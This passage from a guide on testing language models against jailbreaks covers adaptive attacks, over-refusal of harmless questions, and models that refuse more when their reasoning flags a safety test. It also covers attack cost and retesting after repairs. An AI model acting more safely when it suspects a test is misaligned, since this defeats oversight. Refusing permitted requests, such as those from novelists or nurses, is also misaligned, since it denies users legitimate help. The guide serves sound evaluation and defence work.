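Reporting a flaw privately and waiting before publishing it doesn't fully suit jailbreaks. A developer can often block one exact prompt quickly, but fixing the underlying weakness may require new training. A scenario that works on several companies' models has to be reported to all of them. If anyone can download the model, its developer can't repair the copies already in use, so a waiting period protects fewer people.

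Researchers can publish a violation without the prompt that produced it. GAO redacted specific results and model information from its public report, and shared its findings with the companies on request. MLCommons is describing its attacks privately to the owners of the systems it tested, and won't name the papers it took them from. For most findings, a public report can state the guideline, the model version, the general type of scenario and the number of violations, and leave out the scenario itself and the harmful answer.

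## What it shows when no violation is found

Suppose a tester puts 300 refused questions into scenarios, tries each once and finds no violations. The model may be hard to jailbreak, but the tester may also have tried too few scenarios or the wrong ones, or the model may have refused for reasons unrelated to harm. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know how high a violation rate the test could have missed and which other explanations the tester has checked.

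### How much an empty result rules out

If every try has the same probability *p* of a violation and the tries are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* tries is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the solution is approximately

p = 3/n

If 300 tries produce no violation, the tester can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1%. With 30 tries the limit is 10%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%.

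The rule gives too low a limit if the tries are not independent. Ten tries on each of 30 questions make 300 tries, but if the model always violates the guideline on some questions and never on others, only the 30 questions count, and the limit is 10% rather than 1%. Spreading 300 tries evenly over six scenario families also weakens the result, because each family gets only 50 tries and a limit of 6%. Missed violations have a smaller effect. If the judge catches 83% of violations, the 1% limit rises to about 1.2%.

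The limit on the violation rate applies only to scenarios like the ones in the sample. If 300 role-play attempts produce no violations, the rate for translated questions could still be high.

### Why the limit fails against a determined attacker

The 3/n rule puts an upper limit on the average success rate across scenarios, but an attacker looks for the rare scenario that works. Suppose one scenario in 1,000 always works and the others never do. A tester who tries 300 at random has a 74% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who finds one can succeed on every question with it, even though the average success rate is only 0.1%.

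FAR.AI's random search, described earlier, tried 1,000 combinations and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls this result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". By the 3/n rule, fewer than 0.3% of the combinations in the pool are universal for either model. But the pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so it could still contain as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

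A model can also resist fixed scenarios but fail under an adaptive search. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 630 questions about 76 types of crime. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful). Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, averaged 1.3 on plain questions and between 1.1 and 1.5 in five fixed scenarios. Its average approached 4.5 under PAIR, the adaptive method that GUARD-JD was compared with. The researchers used a different judge for the adaptive attacks, so the scores are not strictly comparable. However, the change of judge is unlikely to account for a three-point difference.

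In most categories, Gemma-2B scored about the same under TAP, another adaptive method, as it did on plain harmful questions. A tester who used only TAP would have reported that the model withstood an adaptive attack.

### Harmless questions in the same scenarios

Putting harmless questions into the same scenarios shows whether the model refuses everything in that format. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues asked harmful and harmless questions plainly, then inside an attack template with the text unchanged, then inside the template with letters replaced by look-alike characters. The table gives the share of each kind of question that each model refused.

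| Model | Plain: harmful / harmless | Template only: harmful / harmless | Template and altered letters: harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% / 10% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% / 11% | 92% / 12% | 88% / 33% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96% / 16% | 98% / 46% | 93% / 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% / 1% | 60% / 12% | 91% / 64% |

The four models refused harmful questions with altered letters at similar rates (88–98%), but they differed in how often they refused harmless questions. Qwen still refused harmful questions far more often than harmless ones, while Llama refused nearly all of both.

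Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap:

harm gap = share of harmful questions refused − share of harmless questions refused

Llama's harm gap fell from 83 points to 16 with the template alone and to −1 when the letters were also altered, so most of the drop came from the template. The template barely changed Qwen's gap, but altering the letters reduced it by 25 points. A tester who skips the template-only condition would attribute both drops to the altered letters.

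The harm gap can also show progress that the refusal rate on harmful questions does not. Tülu 3's developers published the model at three stages of its training. At the first stage it refused 99% of harmful questions with altered letters, and at the last it refused 94%, a slight decline that may be due to chance. Over the same period, its refusals of harmless ones fell from 79% to 48%. The harm gap therefore rose from 20 points to 46, because the model had become better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones.

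These results come from small open models and mainly from one way of altering text. With a different alphabet, Llama's harm gap was 18 points instead of zero, so its total failure to distinguish the questions was specific to one encoding.

It is debatable whether refusing all text in an unusual alphabet is a fault, since few people write that way, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. Refusing every request that involves role-play or cites a professional reason does more harm, because novelists and nurses have good reasons to make such requests.

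The harmless questions also need to resemble the harmful ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested jailbreak defences on reasoning, mathematics and programming tasks and on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous. Two of the defences caused refusals on fewer than 1% of the ordinary tasks, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. Al Hasan and Biswas add that a model can do well on XSTest and still refuse many questions in another harmless set, so a report should name the set it used.

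On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced a safety index that includes this control. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless requests about the same types of harm, and gives refusals more weight. It draws on five tests, one of which applies common jailbreak techniques. It currently covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

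A score that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones stops a model from getting a top score by refusing everything, but it can hide very different behaviour. If refusals counted twice as much as answers, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 86, the same as a model with 86% on both. A reader choosing between them needs both rates as well as the score.

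### Questions the model could not read

An altered question may also produce no violation because the model can't read it. Before interpreting a model's refusals, Zhang and colleagues checked whether it could decode the altered text. In one alphabet, Mistral-7B decoded nothing and refused every question, harmful or harmless. Its harm gap was zero. Llama's harm gap had also been zero with look-alike letters, but Llama could read most of that text.

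The tester can check whether the model is able to read a format by asking it to restate harmless questions written in that format. If it can't, the scenario belongs in a separate count. This check may rule out most formats. Of the seven that Zhang and colleagues tried, only two passed on more than one model. The others failed either because the models couldn't read the text or because they often repeated it and the judge took this for a refusal.

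A model that cannot read an attack is protected from it for now, but a more capable successor may be able to read it. GPT-4, for example, could read encoded questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not.

### Missing knowledge

A small model might produce no violations because it doesn't know the answers. Tseng and colleagues considered this explanation for Gemma-2B, which was the smallest of the open models and had the lowest scores in fixed scenarios. It refused 92.4% of plain questions and between 62.9% and 91.9% in the fixed scenarios, and they concluded that its low scores mainly reflected safety training.

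The refusal rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because Tseng and colleagues counted every answer with a harmfulness score of 1 as a refusal. A vague or useless answer could also score 1, and a model without the knowledge would produce that kind of answer.

The paper's other evidence is better. When a jailbreak worked, Gemma-2B could write structured answers with several steps, about as specific as those of larger models. Its high scores under PAIR also suggest that it can answer harmful questions. But the paper's only example is about insurance fraud, which takes little technical knowledge, and the judge did not check whether the answers were correct, so Gemma-2B could still lack the knowledge to answer questions about chemistry or hacking.

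A developer can check more directly whether the model has the necessary knowledge by asking harmless questions that require it, such as textbook problems in the same subject. The developer can also test a version of the model without refusal training. If that version can't answer the forbidden questions either, finding no violation shows little about the model's safeguards. The developer should repeat the diagnostic after giving the model web search or any other source of the missing knowledge.

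### Scenarios the model has seen before

Finding no violation with public jailbreaks may mean only that the model has learned to refuse those particular prompts. The LJ-Bench results include a likely example, a famous role-play prompt that has circulated online for years. The table shows average harmfulness scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Plain question | Famous role-play prompt | PAIR |
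|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| o1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| o3-mini | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |

The prompt worked well on the oldest model but hardly at all on the three newer ones. PAIR, which writes new text for each question, succeeded on all four. It had up to 25 tries per question, so part of its advantage comes from repetition.

A tester can check whether a model has learned to recognise public scenarios by running equal numbers of public scenarios and new ones of the same kind. If the model violates the guideline in none of 300 public scenarios but in 24 of 300 new ones, it has probably learned to recognise the public texts.

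### Recognising a test

Before answering, reasoning models sometimes write that a request looks like a test. If a model refuses more often in such cases, a safety test will overstate how often it refuses in real use.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, collected 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests written in a jailbreak style. They sorted the answers by what the model's reasoning mentioned:

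| Mentioned in the reasoning | Answers | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of the model's abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

The refusal rate for all answers was 44.7%, 10 points higher than for answers that mentioned no test. However, Zhuang and Aranguri chose these 55 requests because they led to the most mentions of tests, so the effect is probably smaller for other requests. The figures also show only a correlation. A model already about to refuse may be more likely to describe the request as a test. They tried to settle this by inserting sentences about tests into the reasoning, but the paper gives contradictory accounts of whether refusals rose or fell.

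Experiments that add a cue to the prompt give clearer evidence of cause. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a cue signalling a safety test raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 13.8 percentage points across four models and six languages. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 3.9 points, so the cue did more than make the models generally cautious.

The effect varies a great deal between models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models and found that 24 could tell tests from real use better than chance. Reframing the situation in the prompt had a statistically significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons on HarmBench, and in the most extreme case compliance rose by 30 points. Recognizing a test can also make a model less careful. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models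 may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences.

Searching a model's reasoning for words such as "test" is not enough to establish whether it recognised a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a harmless programming habit more often in tests than in real use. When they removed every detected mention of a test from the reasoning, a 7-point difference between tests and real use remained in their main model, and a 65-point difference in a smaller one.

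A tester also can't simply switch off the model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified 5,000 internal units linked to mentions of tests and held them at their ordinary levels. The mentions almost disappeared. In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, refusals also fell, but the missing mentions explained only 4–10% of the fall. About half of it occurred because the same units also contribute directly to refusal. If a tester suppresses recognition this way and finds more violations, the cause may be damage to the model's refusals rather than its belief that nobody is testing it.

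To check whether a model refuses more often when it recognizes a test, a tester can run the same questions in scenarios that resemble the product's real conversations, then repeat them with a note that this is a safety test. If the refusal rates are close, recognizing a test probably has little effect on this model. If the note raises refusals sharply, the tester should give more weight to the results without it.

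A model recognizing that it is being tested is a smaller problem with obvious jailbreaks than with realistic requests. If a model refuses an outlandish role-play because it looks like a test, it will probably refuse a real attacker who sends the same text. A finding of no violations then mainly overstates how well the model resists attackers whose messages look ordinary.

### Cost and time to break

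Testers can report their results as the effort a successful jailbreak takes. If they find no violation, they can still report how much effort they spent without success, which keeps readers from mistaking the result for a pass.

FAR.AI measures this in dollars. In the July 2026 results given earlier, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than an estimated $14,000, if one exists. A pass mark would have separated the two pairs but would not have shown that their costs differ by a factor of at least about 50.

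These prices assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's tools. Someone who copies a published jailbreak pays almost nothing. FAR.AI has also published a minimum standard that lists attacks any leading model should withstand because other developers already defend against them. A model that fails the standard lacks known defences, though meeting it does not certify a model as secure.

A tester can get a rough lower limit on cost from the 3/n rule. If each scenario costs *c* dollars to test and a share *q* of them work, a random search costs c/q on average before its first success. After *n* failures, *q* is probably below 3/n, so

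average cost > c × n / 3

A tester who spends $3,000 on random scenarios without finding a violation can be 95% confident that finding one by random search of the same pool costs more than $1,000 on average, a third of the amount spent.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures effort in time. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, reported how long its team took to find universal jailbreaks:

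| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| One model, by subject | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| The latest models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The team had jailbroken every model it had tried. Davies attributes the improvement in robustness mainly to deliberate work by the companies, such as separate classifiers and additional training, because more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak.

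These times describe the models of 2025, and Davies calls them a rough measure. The 10-minute result in the first row came from a public attack that the team already knew, so part of the increase to seven hours was time spent developing a new one. Times also depend on who is attacking. The difference between subjects is more reliable because the same team attacked the same model. That difference is a reason not to assume that a model with no violations found on biological questions has none on other topics.

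Testers who find no violation can report how much effort they made, for example "no violation in 40 hours by two experienced testers, with $3,000 of model use". Readers can then compare this with the effort they expect from an attacker.

### Repair and retest

When a test finds a violation, the developer can block the scenario that produced it or try to change the behaviour behind it. After either repair, a repeat of the original test may find no violation, so the tester needs scenarios the developer hasn't seen.

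In an invented example, a tester finds that a role-play often gets a model to violate its guideline, and the developer prepares two possible repairs:

| Test | Before | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in the reported role-play | 80% | 0% | 4% |
| Violations in unseen role-plays | 60% | 57% | 9% |
| Violations in other scenario families | 30% | 30% | 22% |
| Harmless questions refused in role-plays | 5% | 5% | 11% |

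Repair A looks better if the tester repeats only the reported role-play, but it has blocked little more than that one text. Repair B has changed how the model handles role-plays in general, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless questions. To get these figures, the tester has to leave some role-plays and at least one whole scenario family out of the report to the developer.

Repairing a model against jailbreaks often increases over-refusal, as it did when GPT-3.5 Turbo was repaired against past-tense jailbreaks, but this is not inevitable. Kim and Kim reduced needless refusals without a consistent increase in harmful answers.

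DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, failed even the simplest retest. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that it refused 100% of plain harmful requests about subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but three jailbreaks succeeded on 98–100% of requests in every subject. One was a public jailbreak written for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It took about 15 minutes of effort and succeeded every time without any changes. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, so the loss of quality that jailbreaks usually cause offered little protection.

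Running the known jailbreaks for V3.2 on the new model before release would have exposed this problem while the developer could still repair every copy.

A change that has nothing to do with safety can also weaken a model's refusals. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested activation steering, in which a developer adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour without retraining it. One pattern made models more likely to answer in JSON, a common format for structured data. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%, and had these effects on 400 harmful questions:

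| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original | With JSON steering |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions: harmful answers | 0% | 11.5% |
| Adaptive jailbreak: harmful answers | 77.0% | 88.75% |

This is probably because steering mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where shallow safety training has most of its effect. An answer that starts as structured data has no natural place for an apology. With two other jailbreaks, the rates rose by 4 and 6 percentage points, but each test used only 50 questions, so these increases of two and three questions could be due to chance.

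The resilience gap would not have revealed this deterioration. It was 77 points before the change and 77.25 after, because harmful answers became more common by almost the same amount in both tests. A retest should therefore compare the plain and jailbreak rates separately with their earlier values.

The three models in this study are small and now old, and developers of leading products may not use this kind of steering. But Xiong and colleagues' advice to test the exact configuration that users will get, and to test it again whenever it changes, still applies more widely. For most products, such changes include a new model version, system prompt or output format. The tester can keep one private set of scenarios for comparing versions and add new ones each time, because a set that the developer has used to guide repairs is no longer an unseen test.
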